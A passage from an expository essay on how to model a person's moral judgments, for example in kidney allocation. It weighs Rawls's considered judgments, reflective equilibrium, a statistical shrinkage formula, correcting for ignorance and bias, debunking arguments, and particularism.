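Keswani and colleagues want a model to keep both deliberation and heuristics but leave out errors in applying well-considered rules. They are mainly trying to describe how a person handles the features the person considers relevant, forms informed preferences about them and combines them into a judgment. Their main argument is about trust. One of their interviewees worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. A neural network could predict this person's answers well without addressing that worry.

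In the 1960s Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says. A tired person may say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" and correct it a moment later. A linguist describing that person's grammar ignores the slip. The philosopher John Rawls compared our sense of justice to our sense of grammar, because in both cases we can judge endless new examples without being able to state the principles we rely on. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, later developed the comparison into a theory of universal moral grammar.

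The comparison fits Ana's Friday answer, which she rejected as soon as she saw it. It helps less with Ben, who has no settled rule that he could fail to apply. A deeper problem is that speakers largely settle what is grammatical in their language, so they can hardly all be wrong about it, whereas people who share a moral rule can all be wrong about it. A perfect description of their competence would then include the mistake.

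The main difficulty for this position is deciding which rules are well considered. A committee member might consistently turn down patients with criminal records only because the previous chair did. In the kidney interviews, two participants changed their minds about whether dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A model fitted to their earlier opinions would have preserved a view they gave up during the interview.

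### Keep only considered judgments

Rawls had proposed a stricter filter in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He was looking for principles that could settle conflicts of interest, and wanted to test them against the judgments most likely to be right. He began by choosing the judges, who should be reasonable, well informed, of at least normal intelligence, and able to consider other people's interests as if they were their own. He then counted a judgment as considered only if it met seven conditions:

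- The judge will not suffer for deciding either way.
- The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
- The conflict of interests is real, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
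- The judge did not reach the decision by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

None of these conditions mentions what the judge decides, because judges' agreement with a principle would be no evidence for it if Rawls had defined competent judges as those who accept it. The last condition excludes judgments that people reach by applying a principle, since those can't be used to test that principle either.

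Almost none of the evidence on moral noise would pass this filter. The third condition excludes every trolley case and kidney comparison in the experiments, because they are all hypothetical. The fifth and sixth exclude most of Ben's answers. The seventh probably excludes even Ana's nine good answers, because she reached them by applying her rule, although Rawls does allow common-sense rules such as keeping promises. Excluding them makes sense for his purpose, because they are no evidence that her rule is right, even though they are excellent evidence that she holds it.

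The sixth condition also removes stable disagreement. If a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls counts none of their judgments. He expected individual predilections to cancel out across many judges and many cases. A description of one person's morality should keep those predilections, so the 1951 filter is a poor fit for it.

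By 1971 Rawls had a shorter list of conditions that is easier to apply to one person. It excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments are made when the common excuses for a mistake don't apply. The list may still rely too much on confidence, since the order of the trolley cases affected the answers of even those philosophers who said their opinion was stable.

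Rawls accepted that considered judgments could be wrong, and he let principles correct them. In 1951 he gave the example that people often condemn others for traits those others could not have changed by choice. When someone points out that this conflicts with a principle they find convincing, many withdraw the judgment and keep the principle. Rawls thought it desirable, but not essential, to explain the original judgment, for example by a false belief or a narrow bias.

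Rawls later called the state that a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together "reflective equilibrium". In one version, the person considers only principles that already fit their judgments fairly well, and ends up with a tidier form of their original morality. In the other, they consider every plausible principle and the arguments for it, and may change their views radically. The first version suits someone who wants to describe a person's morality. Rawls preferred the second for moral philosophy, though he doubted that anyone could complete it and left open whether two people who did would agree.

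### How far can a principle override a judgment?

Reflective equilibrium lets a principle override a judgment, but doesn't specify how often it should. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared moral theorising to fitting a curve to noisy data, where the data points are judgments about cases and the curve is a moral theory. A curve that passes through every point will fit the noise as well as the real pattern, so it will predict new points badly. The noisier the points are, the more sense it makes to choose a simple curve that misses some of them. Beckstead concluded that if our moral intuitions are often mistaken, we should rely more on simple principles and worry less when they have counterintuitive implications.

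A standard statistical formula shows how this works. Suppose a principle gives a case the value m, while n judgments of the case average y. If the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimate = m + w × (y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + β² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the typical size of genuine exceptions to the principle, σ is the typical noise in one judgment, and β is the typical size of an error that all the judgments share. The weight w runs from 0, where only the principle counts, to 1, where only the judgments count.

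In a hypothetical example, people score from 0 to 100 how strongly a committee should favour a patient with dependents. A simple principle implies a score of 40, people's judgments average 80, and genuine exceptions to the principle typically shift the score by about 10 points.

| Number of judgments | Noise in each | Shared error | Weight on the judgments | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 60 |
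| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 48 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.96 | 78 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 48 |

With a single noisy judgment, the estimate depends mostly on the principle. A hundred independent judgments average out most of the noise, so the estimate then depends mostly on them. But averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes. In the last row, asking a million people instead of a hundred would still leave the estimate at 48. Asking one person repeatedly would not remove the error either.

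People often contradict themselves when a choice is close, so a principle may reasonably override their judgments there. They rarely waver when a case is clear, as when they judge that a doctor must not kill a patient for organs. A utilitarian who wants to override that judgment can't dismiss it as noise and would have to argue that nearly everyone makes the same error.

The formula doesn't settle who is right about that, because someone has to supply the numbers. If a critic of the principle expects genuine exceptions of 30 points instead of 10, the estimate in the second row rises from 48 to 68. The comparison with curve fitting is also imperfect, because a scientist can often check a curve with a different instrument, while a moral philosopher who looks for new data usually finds more intuitions, which may contain the same shared errors.

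### Correct for ignorance, confusion and partiality

One response to shared errors is to estimate their effects and remove them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Rawls would discard a judgment like this, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would rather work out what the surgeon would have decided in better conditions.

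Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose training a model on hundreds of a surgeon's choices and then correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias. The result would approximate an ideal observer, someone who is informed, rational and impartial. Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong because ideal observers would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the weaker claim that such disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong. The surgeon would still make the decision, but would have a reason to stop and think if the model's answer was different.

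The corrections would come from experiments:

- To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers would give people different amounts of information about the same patients.
- To measure confusion, they would describe each patient by three, six or nine features and see whether the weight on any one feature changed.
- To measure bias, they would hide features such as race, and then check whether the model still favoured one group because of something related, such as a postcode.

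The best argument for this approach is that it holds people to standards they already accept. Nearly everyone criticises other people's moral judgments for being ignorant or biased. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

Correcting for ignorance goes further than removing slips. The committee member who wrongly believes that transplants usually fail in obese patients may apply that belief without any slips. Keswani and colleagues' standard might keep the resulting rule if the person had thought hard about it, but correcting for ignorance would change it.

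Experiments of this kind measure what happens on average. Suppose half of a group choose Patient A before they receive some extra information. Afterwards, 30% of the group switch from A to B and 10% switch from B to A, so support for A falls from 50% to 30%. This result is useful to a hospital that wants to know what an informed public would prefer, but less useful to one doctor who chose A without the information. Since 60% of the people who first chose A switched, the best guess is that the doctor would switch too, though that guess would be wrong 40% of the time. Asking the doctor again with the full facts would be more reliable, at least when there is time.

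Some of the corrections also depend on moral views. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count excessive emotion as a source of error. People who disagree about whether horror at the footbridge case is part of the judgment will disagree about how much horror is excessive.

### Give some intuitions less weight

The philosopher Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have proposed a more drastic correction, which applies to a whole class of intuitions. They use debunking arguments, which are meant to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. In 2005 Singer argued that people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge because our ancestors lived in small groups, where violence was always close and physical. He saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years.

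Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, first sets aside some versions of the argument. The claim that emotional judgments are unreliable needs support, since many philosophers think emotions help us see what matters. Calling an intuition a crude shortcut assumes that we know which answers it should reach. And if evolution discredits the intuition against pushing, it should also discredit the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, because evolution presumably shaped both.

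He then reconstructs the argument that he thinks Singer and Greene mainly rely on:

1. Deontological intuitions come from an emotional process that responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. Deontological intuitions therefore respond to something irrelevant, and unlike utilitarian intuitions they should carry no weight.

Berker doubts the first step because of a case that the philosopher Frances Kamm invented. A trolley is heading for five people who are sitting on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will crush a bystander. Pushing it is a personal harm by the definition Greene's group first used, yet Kamm judges it permissible. Greene later accepted that the definition didn't work.

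If someone finds a better definition, the second step may no longer seem plausible. Greene's group later suggested that people object to harm when the agent's own muscles supply the force. But in the same study, as Berker points out, people who doubted that the plan would save the five were also more likely to condemn it, and this doubt is morally relevant.

The third step has a different problem, because critics of utilitarianism can make the same complaint about utilitarian intuitions. They can say, for instance, that these intuitions ignore the differences between separate people and treat them as containers of well-being. Each side would then be relying on its own intuitions about what is relevant.

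Berker's most important objection is that the argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience. Deleting the word "emotional" from the first step would make the argument no better or worse. It depends only on which features people respond to and whether those features are relevant, and brain scans can't establish their relevance.

This seems right about brain scans, but psychology can still be useful. Experiments can show people that they respond to something they already consider irrelevant, such as a patient's position on the screen. Debunking works badly in the footbridge case, because people disagree about whether it matters how a death comes about.

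Greene drafted a reply in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), then published an argument in 2014 that depends less on judging particular features. He compares moral intuitions to a camera's automatic settings and deliberate reasoning to its manual mode. Automatic settings work well in the situations they were designed for, and intuitions should be reliable where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them by trial and error. Greene thinks it would take a miracle for them to be reliable about problems that are new to us, such as climate change, so we should reason about those instead.

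Kidney allocation is new to most of the people in the experiments. A transplant surgeon has far more experience with it, but that experience may not help with the moral part of the question. The surgeon finds out whether the patient survived, but not whether it was fair to choose that patient. It is unclear how trial and error could train anyone's intuitions about fairness unless we already know which outcomes count as errors.

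Greene also expects people who reason about unfamiliar problems to tend towards utilitarian conclusions. Kahane gives reasons to doubt this. Even people who approve of pushing the man to save five seem to want to prevent a disaster, a more modest aim than maximising everyone's well-being. Kahane predicts that very few of them would push the man to save two people, or to make a larger number much happier, though a utilitarian might have to push him in both cases. A model that gives intuitions less weight must therefore rely on something else, and a person's own reasoning may not supply a utilitarian theory.

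In 1981 the philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking differently, into an intuitive level and a critical level. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles absorbed through upbringing and habit, such as not killing and not lying. At the critical level, they choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare thought critical thinking should be utilitarian, but that people should usually stay at the intuitive level, because someone who calculates under pressure is likely to make mistakes or favour themselves. He would therefore expect a good person to be horrified at pushing the man in front of the trolley. He would not take that horror as evidence against utilitarianism, since upbringing prepares us for ordinary life rather than for such unusual cases.

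On Hare's view, a model of someone's morality should keep their everyday principles and also record when they would reconsider them. This view could describe Ana well, since she worked out her rule carefully and now applies it without reconsidering it every time. It describes many other people less well, because they would not accept a utilitarian test when reconsidering their principles.

### Keep some of the variation

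All these approaches try to remove inconsistency, but some of it may be worth keeping. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example from kidney allocation, having several children counts in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A simple model that gives each child a fixed weight would treat that exception as an error.

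The kidney interviews contain milder examples. Two participants thought child dependents mattered only when the patient or the children were young. A third gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients were more alike in other respects. A model can include exceptions like these if researchers know to look for them. Dancy goes further and thinks no finite list of exceptions would be complete.

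Variation might also come from a conflict that has no single right resolution. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A small improvement to one of two equal options would make it the better choice, but it may not do so when the options are on a par. Suppose Ben can't decide between a parent with a short wait and a childless patient with a long one. Ben might still be unable to decide if the parent stood to gain another six months of life. On Chang's view, he could reasonably choose one patient this week and the other next week.

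It would be hard to confirm this from Ben's choices. He gives 0.4 points to each year of life, so in the Bradley-Terry model an extra six months would raise his chance of choosing the parent only from 50% to 55%. He would still waver, whether the patients had been on a par or he had considered them equal and was weighing them noisily. Researchers would need hundreds of answers to detect a change that small, so it would be simpler to ask him whether the six months settled the matter.

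This position risks excusing any inconsistency, because no two occasions are identical and a defender could always find some difference to explain why someone answered differently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion may be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. A reasonable test is whether the person's answers vary with some feature of the case that they consider relevant, and would do so again. Ben's wavering between two patients whose claims really conflict could pass this test even if he never settles on an answer, provided he can say what the conflict is. Wavering over whether to save an astronaut or a thief probably would not pass.

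In their study of how answers change over several sessions, Keswani and colleagues suggest two approaches for people who use many features and keep contradicting themselves. If these people are still working out what they think, researchers could continue presenting cases and fit the model to the views they eventually settle on. If they have settled on weighing every case in detail, the model could follow their present views and point out the contradictions to them.

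### One tired evening

Suppose Emma, who also sits on Ana's committee, nearly always gives the kidney to the patient with dependents. Late one evening, when she is tired, she gives it to the other patient and can't say why. In a second version, she explains that this patient has waited nine years and shouldn't keep losing to people who happen to have children.

| What the model should keep | Emma can't say why | Emma gives her reason |
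|---|---|---|
| The rule without the slips | Drop the answer as a slip | Add an exception for long waits, if she applies it elsewhere |
| Considered judgments | Set aside everything she decided while tired | Ask again when she is rested, then see which principle she would revise |
| Corrected judgments | Replace it with what she would say when rested and informed | Keep it if it survives rest and better information |
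| Less intuition on new problems | Give it little weight, along with her usual preference if that is also a gut feeling | Examine the reason, including the intuition about fairness behind it |
| Some of the variation | Look for a feature that might explain it before dropping it | Keep it as an exception or a real conflict |

In the first version, most of the positions imply that the odd answer should have little influence on the model, but they differ on how to treat her other answers. Someone who keeps only considered judgments has to set aside all the decisions Emma made while tired, including those that fit her usual pattern. Removing only the surprising one would make her look more consistent than she is and discard any evidence against her usual rule. Someone who distrusts intuitions about unfamiliar problems may be more worried by her steady preference for parents than by the one exception.

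Emma's silence is weak evidence that she had no reason. People can follow a heuristic without noticing, so she may have responded to the nine-year wait without being able to name it. Her explanation in the second version is not conclusive either, if Haidt is right about how people use reasons.

The committee could check by giving her new pairs when she is rested, each with a parent who has waited a short time and a childless patient who has waited a long time. If she chooses the childless patient in most of them, the model should include the exception, however tired she was when she first made it. If she chooses the parent every time and no longer defends her original answer, that answer was probably a slip.

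Emma might keep choosing parents while insisting that people who have waited a long time should come first. A forecaster should then expect her to choose the parent. But anyone describing her morality would have to decide whether to rely on her choices or her stated view, and could start by showing her that they conflict.
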